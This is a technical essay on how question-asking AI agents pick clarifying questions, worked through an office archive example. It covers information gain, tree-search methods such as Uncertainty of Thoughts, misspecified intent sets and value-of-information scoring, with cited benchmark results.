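The archive request shows a milder version of the problem. "Move or copy?" and "Do you want the calendar quarter's reports moved?" both split the weight 0.6 to 0.4, so they tie at 0.97 bits. Starting with the first always takes two questions, while starting with the second takes 1.9 on average but sometimes three. Looking two questions ahead favors the first plan, which provides 1.85 bits by then, compared with 1.57 for the second. That is the right choice if the agent can ask at most two questions, but the second plan is better if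 the agent just wants a low average, though the averages differ by only 0.1 questions.

### The Uncertainty of Thoughts tree

Uncertainty of Thoughts was an early attempt to make language models plan their questions. Hu and colleagues build a tree of possible conversations before each question:

1. The model proposes three questions.
2. For each question, it sorts the remaining possibilities by the answer they would lead to, yes or no. Each answer becomes a branch with its own shorter list.
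3. On each branch, the model proposes three follow-up questions and sorts the shorter list again.
4. This continues for three steps, or until a list runs out.

If each step adds one level of questions, a full tree contains 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 questions. The agent asks the user only one of them before building a new tree.

Every question in the tree gets a reward based on its information gain at that point. Hu and colleagues thought the differences in gain were too small in the range that matters, so they divide the gain by a factor that penalises uneven splits:

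reward = gain ÷ (1 + |P(yes) − P(no)| ÷ λ)

They set λ to 0.4, which has this effect:

| Split | Information gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The last two rows are the splits for "Move or copy?" and "Calendar or fiscal?" They differ by about 10% in information gain and almost 50% in reward.

The agent then adds up the rewards along each path from the first question to the end of the tree to get the path's accumulated reward. It works backwards from the ends of the paths to get each first question's expected reward. Where the user answers, it averages the two branches, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. Where the agent would ask a question, it takes the unweighted average over the three follow-ups. The agent asks the first question with the highest expected reward.

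Without the penalty, the expected gains of successive questions sum to the information in all the answers together. Asking "Move or copy?" and "Calendar or fiscal?" gains 0.97 + 0.88 = 1.85 bits in either order. The penalised rewards don't add up this way. With the archive weights, they sum to 1.09 if the agent asks about moving first and 1.10 if it asks about the quarter first, although both plans settle everything in two questions.

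The penalty seems to have made little difference. With GPT-3.5, it changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points on each of five datasets. On troubleshooting, plain information gain did slightly better (67.9% against 67.1%).

Averaging the values of the follow-ups is a stranger choice, because the agent picks its next question. Suppose "Which is your default account?" has three possible follow-ups: "Do you mean the default one?", which is worth 1 bit, and two irrelevant questions worth 0 bits each. The average is 0.33 bits, but an agent that picks the best follow-up gains 1 bit.

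Even so, averaging worked better in the experiments. With GPT-4, the agent found 71.2% of the targets in Twenty Questions when it averaged over follow-ups and 63.7% when it counted only the best one. In troubleshooting, the figures were 67.3% and 62.6%. Hu and colleagues think that counting only the best follow-up neglects exploration. Another possible reason is that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, so one overrated follow-up can make a first question look better than it is.

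### What the tree contributed

These are the closed-set results with GPT-4:

| Task | Success with direct prompting | Success with the tree | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, 111 common things | 50.5% | 71.2% | 16.5 → 13.5 |
| Medical diagnosis, 5 diseases | 91.3% | 97.0% | 3.3 → 2.1 |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 43.7% | 67.3% | 17.1 → 11.8 |

On these three tasks the gains were smaller when the model had to come up with the possibilities itself.

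The tree uses far more computation than direct prompting, so Hu and colleagues also compared it with methods that use about as many tokens. The method that came closest was an adapted version of Tree of Thoughts, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and rates them itself. The adapted prompt tells the model to look for questions that halve the list. In medical diagnosis, this version reached 86.7% with about 9,300 tokens, compared with 92.5% for Uncertainty of Thoughts with about 9,200. With its tree pruned to use roughly half as many tokens, Uncertainty of Thoughts reached 88.4%, compared with 85.1% for a shallower version of the adapted Tree of Thoughts.

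The calculated reward accounts for part of this lead. Using it in the adapted Tree of Thoughts in place of the model's own ratings raised success by 5.9% on average. The paper's own method did worse when it used the ratings instead, though it still beat the adapted Tree of Thoughts.

Looking ahead seems to have contributed less than the method's name suggests. A version that looked only one step ahead performed strongly, and success rose gradually as the depth increased to three, where the experiments stopped because of the cost. Much of the improvement over direct prompting therefore came from listing the possibilities and splitting them evenly, which a one-step method also does.

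The models in these experiments are now old, and a later test with a newer one was much less favourable. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 play Twenty Questions with the same 111 things. Direct prompting identified 57.7% of them and the paper's version of Uncertainty of Thoughts identified 60.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. That version differed from the original in looking two questions ahead and counting the best follow-up instead of the average.

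### Later tree searches

Arnould and colleagues traced the poor result to hard deletion. The tree search ended its games after 7.2 questions on average, often because one imperfect answer had removed the right target. They changed the update so that a contradicting answer multiplies a possibility's weight by 0.3 instead of zero, and they let the agent stop once one possibility reached 80%. Without looking any further ahead, the same search then found 90.1% of the targets, using 12.8 questions on average.

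Their own method, CA-BED, also looks two questions ahead, but the model assigns a probability to each answer under each possibility instead of sorting the list into two groups. CA-BED found 82.9% of the targets, somewhat fewer than the softened version of Uncertainty of Thoughts. But on a set of murder mysteries with five suspects each, it named the right suspect 46% of the time, against 33% for the softened version and 28% for direct prompting. Evidence in a murder mystery rarely clears a suspect completely, so graded probabilities should matter more there.

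Arnould and colleagues also gave finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it for the answer. In Twenty Questions, it named the right target 94.6% of the time from conversations with direct prompting and 85.6% of the time from those with CA-BED. In the murder mysteries, the figures were 94.9% and 43.0%. The researchers point out that direct prompting often leads to explicit guesses, and a confirmed guess makes the answer easy to identify. But if the transcripts from direct prompting contain that much information, the original questioner's main weakness may have been drawing conclusions from the answers rather than choosing what to ask.

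The cost of building a full tree led other researchers to search it selectively. Chopra and Shah (2025), in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, use a technique best known from programs that play Go. Before each question, the agent makes ten passes through the tree. On each pass it picks a question by the rule

average reward so far + 0.2 × √(ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to this question)

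The second term is large for questions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent explores these occasionally but spends most of its passes on questions that have done well. It then follows random continuations for up to three levels and adds the resulting reward to every question on the path. The agent keeps the tree between conversations, so a question generated for one user is available for the next.

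With GPT-4o as the questioner, this compares with Uncertainty of Thoughts as follows:

| | Uncertainty of Thoughts | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting: success | 59.5% | 74.5% |
| Troubleshooting: planning calls per conversation | 41.9 | 4.1 |
| Twenty Questions: success | 74.8% | 85.6% |
| Twenty Questions: planning calls per conversation | 5.9 | 4.9 |

The saving is tenfold in troubleshooting but small in Twenty Questions, where every game starts from the same list and both methods can reuse most of their questions. Successful troubleshooting conversations also lengthened from 8.1 to 10.2 turns.

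Chopra and Shah also tried giving a bonus to questions that had led to success with similar problems. In the archive case, an agent would come to favour "Move or copy?" if that question had helped with earlier requests about old reports. With GPT-4o, the bonus raised success on the five-disease task from 87.5% to 99.0% but lowered it slightly in troubleshooting, to 72.5%. The agent learns only from conversations that succeed, so a question that often misleads users gets no penalty.

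### Training a model to look ahead

A developer can also build the lookahead into training, so that the agent doesn't need a tree when it talks to users. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) reward a model for the information it gains over the next one, two or three questions, giving less weight to each later question.

They first tested this on a task in which a one-step agent is bound to choose badly. The task has 32 diseases and 24 tests, with the tests divided into three blocks of eight. Only one block is useful for any given patient. A 25th test reveals which block that is but gives no information about the disease. A model trained on one-step rewards learned to start with an ordinary test, while a model trained on two-step rewards learned to find the useful block first. After one test, the two-step model identified 3.1%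 of the diseases and the one-step model identified 5.2%. After five tests, the two-step model identified 75.0% and the one-step model 30.2%. They trained each model only once, but the gap is large and has a clear explanation.

In Twenty Questions, the benefit was much smaller. Over three questions, the model trained on two-step rewards gained about 0.02 bits more per question than the model trained on one-step rewards. Training on three-step rewards gave a slightly smaller improvement.

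Kriz and colleagues also examined how often planning would change the choice of question. They had GPT-5 propose four questions at various points in a game about animals, then simulated eight continuations of each. The question with the best one-step score was also the best over several questions only 20–40% of the time early in the game, rising to 60–70% later. But choosing the question that was best over several questions left 25.8 possible animals after two questions, compared with 28.0 when choosing by the one-step score, so when the two methods chose different questions, those questions were usually almost equally good. Even this difference may be overstated, because they seem to have used the same eight continuations to choose a question and to measure its result, which favours questions whose simulated continuations happened to go well.

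*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a related reward for open-domain conversations. The reward is the immediate gain from a question plus the average result of several simulated continuations, minus a penalty for each turn. A question that makes no progress gets the average value of the alternatives at that point, minus the penalty for that turn.

### Guarantees for one-step choice

Choosing questions by looking only one step ahead has a mathematical guarantee when each interpretation determines the answer to every question. In that case, if the questions are yes-or-no, this means asking the one for which yes and no are closest to equally likely, a method known as generalised binary search.

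The guarantee comes from diminishing returns, but not in bits. In the archive example, "Calendar or fiscal?" is worth 0.88 bits at the start and 0.92 bits after the worker has said "move", so its information gain can go up. The quantity that behaves well is the total weight that an answer is expected to rule out, measured as a share of the original weight. If *a* is the weight of the remaining interpretations that predict "yes" and *b* the weight of those that predict "no", this is

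expected weight ruled out = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Earlier answers can only shrink *a* and *b*, and the formula's value falls when either shrinks. For "Calendar or fiscal?", the value is 0.42 at the start, 0.27 after "move" and 0.15 after "copy". At any point, the formula ranks yes-or-no questions in the same order as information gain, so an agent picks the same question whichever it maximises.

This property is called adaptive submodularity. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) proves that one-step choice then has the same guarantees as the corresponding method for problems where nothing is learned along the way. With a fixed number of questions, one-step choice rules out, on average, at least 63% as much weight as the best possible plan. The guarantee weakens gradually if the choices are imperfect. An agent whose chosen question is always at least half as good as the best one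 still achieves at least 39%. This matters for language models because their scores are only estimates. A related result applies when the agent asks questions until it is certain. The average number of questions is then at most the minimum multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1 ÷ (the smallest weight).

These are worst-case figures, and one-step choice usually does much better. They also compare one-step choice only with other plans that use the same questions. If the model never proposes "Move or copy?", even the best of those plans won't include that question.

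The account example falls outside the guarantee because knowing that the user means A doesn't determine the answer to either question. The value of "Do you mean the default one?" rises from zero to 1 bit once the agent knows the default. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) extends the guarantees to problems where returns diminish only approximately, using a ratio that compares the gains from single steps with the gain from taking them together. Here each question alone provides no information and the two together provide 1 bit, so the ratio is zero and no guarantee remains.

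### Noise that hides a second unknown

Not all noise causes this problem. If workers misread "Move or copy?" at random, their errors don't help the agent predict how they will answer the next question. But the account answers are linked, because a user who means A means the default account exactly when A is the default. These answers look random only because the interpretation leaves out which account is the default.

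Suppose the answers are independent once the interpretation is known. Sengupta (2026) proves in *Depth or Description?* that if no single question would change the agent's beliefs, no series of questions would either. So if anything is worth asking, an agent whose interpretations contain everything that links the answers will always see some value in a first question.

This causes a problem for tree search. CA-BED predicts each answer from the interpretation and the question alone, without the earlier conversation, so it can reuse predictions throughout the tree. With only A and B on its list, it would give "Do you mean the default one?" a 50% chance of a "yes" even after learning that A is the default. It would therefore value the pair of questions at zero, however far ahead it looked. Uncertainty of Thoughts includes the conversation, but it has to put each account under either "yes" or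 "no". If it puts both under "no" for "Is A your default account?", a "yes" from the user leaves no accounts on its list.

The simplest fix is to add the missing detail to the interpretations. The agent would then list four interpretations, one for each combination of which account is the default and whether the user means the default. Each of the two questions splits this list in half and scores 1 bit, so a one-step agent asks both and works out the account.

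But adding details to the interpretations can also lead the agent to ask a worse question. Sengupta considers the same two-question puzzle with an irrelevant third question that has four equally likely answers. If the interpretations include that answer too, the irrelevant question scores 2 bits and the agent asks it first. The agent then can't find out what it needs within a limit of two questions. A full search that scores only the final decision is unaffected, because including an irrelevant detail doesn't change how useful any answer is. Interpretations should therefore include whatever links the useful answers, and as little else as possible.

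A different score considers only pairs of interpretations that call for different actions, and measures how much of their weight an answer would eliminate. In the account example, learning the default account eliminates three of the four such pairs. This score still has diminishing returns, and a later version handles noisy answers. But the guarantee is little use for short conversations. In Sengupta's smallest test of this kind, the agent could ask three questions, and the guarantee would have required about 28.

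### When looking further ahead is worth the cost

The number of paths in a full search grows exponentially with the number of questions planned ahead. With five candidate questions and two possible answers, looking three questions ahead means examining about (5 × 2)³ = 1,000 paths. A faster method is to try each first question and assume that the agent will choose each later one by looking only one step ahead, which takes about 5 × 2³ = 40 paths. That would be enough for the original account example if the answer model's predictions depended on earlier replies, because the second question looks valuable as soon as the first has an answer. Sengupta found that a method of this kind nearly matched a full three-step search on a set of artificial tasks, with about a twelfth of the work.

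Outside such tasks, looking further ahead rarely helped. In tests on nine real datasets, an agent chose which measurements to take before classifying each example. Looking three steps ahead instead of two raised its average score by only 0.01, which was within the margin of error, and nearly all of that gain came from two datasets.

Sengupta also tested planning with answers from language models, using the 111 items from Uncertainty of Thoughts. Two models, Qwen and GLM, each wrote 32 yes-or-no questions and answered them repeatedly for every item. After seven questions, a planner that looked three questions ahead identified 48–50% of the items when the test answers came from the model it had planned for, but only 18–19% when they came from the other model. In a repeat with 188 items, looking three questions ahead instead of two raised the share identified by about 4 percentage points. Switching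 to the other model's answers caused a much larger loss, most of which was recovered by planning for both models' ways of answering. Predicting the answers better would therefore have helped these planners far more than looking further ahead.

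## When the true intent is missing from the set

So far, the agent has assumed that the worker meant one of the four things on its list. Suppose instead that the worker used "last quarter's reports" to mean the reports written last quarter, while all four interpretations are about reports that cover the quarter. Each month's sales report comes out early in the following month, so the ones written from January to March cover December, January and February. The agent asks "Calendar or fiscal?" and then "Move or copy?", and the worker truthfully answers "calendar" and "move". Only one interpretation remains, so its probability is 1 and the entropy is zero. The agent moves the reports for January, February and March. It has moved the March report, which the worker still needed, and left December's in the folder.

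The question "Should March's sales report be archived?" would have exposed the mistake. But the answer is "yes" under all four interpretations, so the question's expected information gain is zero and the agent has no reason to ask it.

### A "something else" entry

The obvious fix is to add a fifth entry, "something else", with a weight of 0.1, and scale the other four down to total 0.9. The agent doesn't know how a worker who means something else would answer, so it gives each answer a probability of one half under this entry.

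| Interpretation | Start | After "calendar" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, move | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.935 |
| Calendar, copy | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fiscal, move | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fiscal, copy | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.065 |

The fifth entry, "something else", is the true one, but its weight has fallen because it gave each answer a probability of only 0.5, while "calendar, move" predicted both with certainty. The less expected answers "fiscal" and "copy" would have raised the weight of "something else" to 0.22. The agent could avoid this drift by assuming that people with unlisted meanings answer like the average of everyone else, which would leave the weight at 0.1 after any of these answers.

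With the entry added, the March question has a 5% chance of a "no" and scores 0.19 bits. But every other question on which the listed interpretations agree gets the same score, including "Should I leave the office's holiday photos where they are?" The scores give the agent a reason to look outside its list, but they don't help it choose which of these questions to ask.

"Something else" also stands for many meanings. If its weight reached 1, the entropy would be zero, but the agent still couldn't identify which files to archive. A high weight on this entry should therefore make the agent look for new interpretations instead of acting.

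The entry for unlisted meanings works better if users can say that none of the options fits. Suppose this entry has a weight of 0.1, and people with an unlisted meaning say "neither" half the time, while everyone else says it 2% of the time. One "neither" then raises the weight to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.018), or about 0.74.

But our worker has no reason to answer "neither" to "Calendar or fiscal?", because "calendar" is correct. If both questions offer "neither" and the worker doesn't choose it, the agent takes this as evidence that its list is complete, and the weight falls to about 0.02. Adding "neither" to a question that doesn't address the misunderstanding makes the agent more confident in its mistake.

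So the question should spell out what the listed interpretations take for granted. "Do you want the reports about January to March, the reports about February to April, or neither?" gives the worker a chance to notice the word "about". Similarly, late in a conversation, Hu and colleagues' prompts list the remaining possibilities and add "or other". The model can then guess something that isn't on the list, but the scoring gives "other" no weight, so it doesn't affect which questions look informative.

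### Why more answers don't help

Bayes' rule compares the listed interpretations only with one another. Suppose the agent asks a worker 50 questions as noisy as the one about the shared folder, where people who want copies say "yes" 90% of the time and people who want the files moved say it 20% of the time. The worker wants neither and says "yes" to 35. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule favours copying by about two billion to one, although someone who wanted copies would have said "yes" about 45 times.

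For a worker who says "yes" 70% of the time, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly each hypothesis predicts the answers:

0.7 × log₂(0.7 ÷ *q*) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ (1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the predicted chance of a "yes". The result is 0.22 bits per answer for copying (*q* = 0.9) and 0.84 for moving (*q* = 0.2). Copying gains an average of 0.62 bits on moving per answer, or 31 bits over 50 answers.

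Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general version of this result in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. If the prior excludes the truth, probability gathers around the allowed hypotheses that diverge least from it, so the agent settles on the closest intent on its list.

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior sometimes never settles. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the only hypotheses are that heads comes up a quarter or three-quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of three-quarters and each tail divides them by three. Starting from even odds, ten more heads than tails gives odds of 59,049 to 1. Because heads and tails will each be far ahead at different times, an observer would be nearly certain of one hypothesis and later nearly certain of the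 other.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts a wrong model, which more data generally don't fix, with a bad prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. A few answers can correct an agent that gives the fiscal quarter too little weight, but an interpretation missing from the set stays at zero weight whatever the worker says.

One remedy Jewson reviews is to raise each answer's probability to a power below 1 before multiplying, so that every answer counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the 50 answers would favour copying by about 8.5 to one instead of two billion to one. That confidence is more sensible, but copying still ranks first.

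### Questions chosen under a wrong model

An agent that chooses its own questions uses its list of possible intents both to interpret answers and to decide what to ask. Rainforth and colleagues warn that adaptive experiments can therefore fail badly. The method measures only the uncertainty within its model, not whether the model is right, and it can get stuck repeating nearly the same measurement.

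In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) describe an experimenter who has to find two hidden objects by measuring signal strength at chosen points. When the model was right, the standard method measured close to both objects and located them. When some readings were corrupted in a way the model didn't allow for, the standard method misjudged which areas needed exploring and failed to find the objects. Their method gives suspicious readings less influence on both the updated beliefs and the choice of the next measurement, and it found both objects. But it is designed for outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. The worker's "calendar" is neither, so this kind of robustness wouldn't have helped the archive agent.

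*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that experiments optimised under a wrong simulator can be ineffective or, in extreme cases, counterproductive. It treats the problem as a max–min decision, choosing the option whose worst case is best. To use this approach, a clarifying agent would need some idea of how its list of possible intents might be wrong.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse how the choice of data affects the resulting error. They divide the squared error of a prediction into three parts:

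error = (best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (learned − best)

"Best" is the best prediction the wrong model could make, and "learned" is the one it makes after seeing the data. Suppose the truth is 10 and the model's best prediction is 8. If it learns to predict 7, the parts are 4, 1 and 4, for a total of 9. If it learns to predict 9, the parts are 4, 1 and −4, for a total of 1. The learned prediction is equally far from the model's best in both cases, but in the second case the two mistakes partly cancel.

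Expected information gain doesn't account for the third part or for whether the data resemble the cases the model will handle later. Tang and colleagues added terms for both, and their method beat one that selected data only for how informative they were. They were predicting numerical outcomes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to conversations. But it suggests that an agent should sometimes ask about an ordinary file it is about to archive, such as March's report, even when every intent on its list implies the same answer.

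Answers to badly chosen questions can still be useful. Rainforth and colleagues note that data gathered under a wrong model can still support correct conclusions if the later analysis uses a correct one. Here, it is still true that the worker means the calendar quarter and wants the files moved. If the agent later adds "reports written last quarter" to its list, it can reuse both answers, provided it kept the conversation and not just the weights.

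### What a complete list is worth

Hu and colleagues also ran their tree search, Uncertainty of Thoughts, without giving it a complete list of possibilities. These are the success rates with GPT-4 in this open set and in the closed set:

| Task | Direct prompting, open → closed | Tree search, open → closed |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, common things | 48.6% → 50.5% | 55.3% → 71.2% |
| Twenty Questions, larger set of objects | 16.5% → 30.5% | 28.0% → 37.5% |
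| Medical diagnosis, DX | 44.2% → 91.3% | 49.1% → 97.0% |
| Medical diagnosis, MedDG | 45.7% → 72.3% | 67.4% → 88.0% |
| Troubleshooting | 38.4% → 43.7% | 43.5% → 67.3% |

The largest difference is on DX, where the complete list nearly doubled the tree search's success rate. But the complete list helped direct prompting just as much, by 47 points, even though direct prompting doesn't calculate anything from a list. DX has only five diseases, allows five turns, and doesn't end the conversation after a wrong guess, so an agent that named the diseases one after another would always succeed. In the open set, the agent first has to think of the right disease.

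The two conditions differ in other ways. Without the complete list, the model wrote a new list after every answer, with 10 entries in Twenty Questions and 5 in the other tasks. Hu and colleagues had tried lengths from 5 to 50 and kept those that performed best. In Twenty Questions, the open-set agent also asked its first three questions by direct prompting, before it had a list. Its failures could therefore come from a missing target, a list that changed too much between turns or a weaker start. The paper doesn't report how often the right answer was missing from the list.

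The results for the common things and the troubleshooting cases are better evidence that a complete list matters to the scoring itself. The list raised the success rate of direct prompting by 2 points on the common things and 5 on the troubleshooting cases, but it raised the tree search's rate by 16 and 24. The size of the effect depends on the model, though. With Claude 3 Opus, the tree search found 63.1% of the common things without the list and 66.7% with it.

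### Writing a new list after each answer

An open set does not always hurt performance this much. Choudhury and colleagues never gave their agent the list of targets, but with Mistral Large it found 95 of 100 animals and 91 of 100 celebrities. It found only 58 of 100 miscellaneous things, perhaps because that category is broader. The agent adds new candidates at every turn and checks them against the conversation. Without that check, its success with GPT-4o on animals fell from 93% to 25%, so adding candidates is of little use on its own.

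Kobalczyk and colleagues also write a new list at every turn, but their score is based on the assumption that some entry on the list would produce the true answer, so it doesn't account for a reply such as "neither".

New lists help when the answers point to the missing possibility. A model may leave the pangolin off its first list, but it will probably include it once the answers establish that the animal has scales and eats ants. But the answers "calendar" and "move" don't point to the difference between a report written in a quarter and a report about that quarter, so a new list may well repeat the same misunderstanding in different words. Instructions to vary the list help only if they lead the model to vary this part of the interpretation.

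Choudhury and colleagues' agent has another safeguard. When only one name is left, it asks "Is it a pangolin?" instead of stopping. If the answer is "no", the agent has used one question, and it adds the answer to the history and keeps searching. It treats the last candidate as a guess to test, even though entropy is zero. An office agent could do the same, but a description of an intent can repeat the original ambiguity, whereas an animal's name identifies the animal. For example, our worker would say yes to "Do you want the calendar quarter's reports moved?"

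### Noticing answers that nothing predicted

An agent can also watch for answers that are unlikely under every interpretation on its list. If "neither" has a probability of 0.02 under all of them, hearing it is a good reason to rebuild the list. In the example with 50 answers, copying came out far more probable than moving, but someone who wanted copies would say "yes" 35 times or fewer in less than one in ten thousand such conversations. Copying fit the answers better than moving did but still fit them badly, and a simple check on the number of "yes" answers would have revealed this.

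False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. If users whose intent is on the list say "neither" 2% of the time, about 10% of them will say it at least once in five questions. A surprising answer may also be a mistake. Suppose "something else" has a weight of 0.065 and the worker says "no" to archiving March's report. If one worker in 20 answers that question wrongly, the weight rises to 0.41, so a mistake is still the more likely explanation. If one in 100 does, it rises to 0.78. The agent needs a good estimate of the error rate to decide whether to repeat the question or rethink its list.

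In the opening example, neither answer was surprising enough to suggest that an intent was missing. The agent had given "calendar" a probability of 0.7 and then "move" a probability of 0.57. A surprising answer can reveal a missing intent only if the agent asks a question that a user with that intent would answer differently from users with the intents in the set.

### Estimating how much is missing

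The weight of 0.1 for "something else" was invented, but an agent could estimate it from repeats. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next observation will be something new at

number of things seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a company has a record of what 50 workers meant by this request. The four listed meanings account for 19, 15, 9 and 5 of them, and the other two workers each meant something that nobody else did. The estimate is 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. It is rough because there are so few one-off meanings, and the true figure could easily be twice as high.

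If the samples come from a language model instead of people, the estimate gives the chance that the model's next interpretation will be new, not the chance that the user means something the model hasn't produced. If the model never produces an interpretation about when the reports were written, every interpretation in a thousand samples may appear more than once, and the estimate will be zero. The observations also have to be independent. A list written in one go, with instructions not to repeat anything, contains every entry exactly once, so the formula returns 100%.

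Conformal prediction takes another approach, using past cases to decide how many candidates to keep. Tran and colleagues propose it for image searches, and for the archive agent it would work like this:

1. Collect past requests for which the true meaning is known, say 99 of them.
2. For each, rank the interpretations by weight and add up the weights from the top until the true one is included. That total is the request's score.
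3. For 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold.
4. For a new request, keep interpretations from the top for as long as their total weight stays within the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.92, the agent would keep the first three archive interpretations, whose weights add up to 0.9, and drop "fiscal, copy". The kept set is guaranteed to contain the true meaning at least 90% of the time, even if the weights are poor, because poor weights only make the sets larger.

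The guarantee requires the new request to be exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means it could have been any of them. Requests from a new department with different habits would break this condition. The 90% is also an average over all requests, so the rate could be 95% for most of the company and 60% for finance. Tran and colleagues reduce that problem by calculating a separate threshold for each type of query.

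They can also assume that the target is in a fixed collection of images, whereas an agent that writes its own list of possible meanings can't assume that the true one is on it. If the true meaning of a past request was missing from its list, that request has no finite score, because going further down the list would never reach it. If this happened in 10 or more of the 99 cases, the 90th smallest score would be infinite, and no cutoff on a finite list would give 90% coverage. Calibration can therefore show that the lists are too incomplete, but it can't supply the missing meanings. Choudhury and colleagues note a similar restriction in an earlier method that uses the size of conformal sets to choose questions. That method needs a finite set of labels, predefined questions and extra data for calibration.

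Tran and colleagues also state that the guarantee still holds after each answer. That doesn't follow from the calibration they describe, which uses queries without conversation. A search reaches a second turn only if its first candidate set was large, so the searches that do are not typical. Calibrating on whole conversations by the same agent would be safer.

### Letting the user reveal the missing meaning

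The most direct remedy is to ask an open question before building a list. "Which reports do you want archived, and what should happen to them?" might get the reply "Everything we wrote from January to March, just move it." Hu and colleagues similarly started Twenty Questions with three broad questions because they worried that a list made too early could misdirect the search, but they didn't report a test of this choice. Expected information gain doesn't count the benefit of asking before building a list, so the designer would have to add the open question as a rule.

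If the worker only repeats "last quarter's reports", the agent can still show what it is about to do. It should show the files themselves, because a summary such as "the calendar quarter's reports" could hide the mistake. The worker can see that the March report shouldn't be there without knowing which interpretations the agent considered, or even that the request was ambiguous.

Suppose "something else" has a weight of 0.065 after the two answers. If workers notice a wrong file list 80% of the time and accept a correct one 98% of the time, a worker's acceptance of the list lowers that weight to about 0.014. Asking about one random file would be a weaker check. The agent and the worker disagree about only two of the last 12 monthly reports, December and March, so a random file would expose the mistake one time in six.

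People probably read a list of three files more carefully than a list of 400. For a long list, the agent could show the files just inside and just outside its date range, where interpretations of "last quarter" are most likely to differ.

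## When less uncertainty does not give a better result

Even when the true intent is on its list, an agent can ask the question that removes the most uncertainty and still do little for the user. Suppose getting the archive request exactly right is worth 1 to the office worker. If the agent picks the right quarter but moves files it should have copied, or copies files it should have moved, the result is worth 0.9, because the worker can fix that in a minute. Archiving the wrong quarter's reports is worth 0.

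An agent that acts at once should move the calendar quarter's reports. This is exactly right with probability 0.4 and nearly right with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.67 on average. Asking a question first changes that as follows:

| Question | Information gain | Expected result after the answer | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move or copy? | 0.97 bits | 0.70 | 0.03 |
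| Calendar or fiscal? | 0.88 bits | 0.96 | 0.29 |

The question "Move or copy?" has the highest information gain, but it leaves a 30% chance of archiving the wrong quarter, the only mistake that matters much. If the worker will answer only one question, the agent should ask about the quarter.

The last column is the value of information:

value of information = Σ P(answer) × (best expected reward after that answer) − best expected reward now

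The expected value of an answer can't be negative for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The value is zero if every answer leads to the same action. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline can help the agent choose, but asking which airline the user prefers can't, even though the answer may reveal a lot about the user.

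### Information gain as a special case

Suppose that instead of archiving anything, the agent only has to state a probability for each interpretation, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. It does best by stating its actual weights, which earns Σ *w* log₂ *w* on average. This is the negative of the entropy, or −1.85 for the archive request. After "Move or copy?" the average is −0.88, so asking raises the average reward by 0.97, exactly the question's information gain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this substitution to build REIGN, the information-gain version of their method. The equality also requires that there is no penalty for asking and that the agent learns nothing from acting.

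A logarithmic reward increases by the same amount each time the probability of the true meaning doubles, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as going from 0.5 to 1. For an agent that has to archive some files, the first change is almost no help, while the second removes all doubt about what the user means.

With other rewards, the two scores can rank questions the same way. This tends to happen when each interpretation calls for a different action and all mistakes are equally bad. In the archive example, if the right quarter with the wrong operation (moving instead of copying, or the reverse) were also worth 0, "Move or copy?" would improve the expected result by 0.3 and "Calendar or fiscal?" by 0.2, the same order as information gain. The order changes once that mistake is worth more than 0.25. The agent therefore needs only a rough estimate that the mistake is fairly minor, not the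 exact value of 0.9.

### When all mistakes count equally

In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information is the value of learning the whole truth. For the archive request it is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and no series of questions can be worth more. Rao and Daumé (2018) applied this idea to clarifying questions in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*. They trained a neural network to rank questions by how useful the answer was likely to be. Their data were about 77,000 posts from technical help forums, each paired with a clarifying question and its answer, and they compared the rankings with expert judgments on 500 of the posts.

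Suri and colleagues give the same name to the score their tool-calling agent uses. It is how much a question is expected to raise the probability of the leading tool call, which is equivalent to a reward of 1 for the right call and 0 for any other. On the archive request, the scores are again 0.3 and 0.2, so their agent would also ask "Move or copy?" first. The agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for each earlier question about the same parameter, and acts once the best remaining score falls below a tenth of the leading call's certainty.

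On ambiguous requests, the agent also outperformed the method based on sampled solutions with a second model, Qwen2.5-14B. It got 54.6% of calls correct against 43.0%, and asked 1.41 questions per task instead of 2.45. With GPT-4o, it still asked 1.08 questions per task when requests already contained every detail, though the other methods asked at least 2.10. The agent asks fewer questions partly because of the repeat penalty. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 cut questions by 18% on ambiguous requests and by about a quarter on the rest, with little effect on accuracy. The compared methods also represent the request differently, so the results don't show that this score beats information gain.

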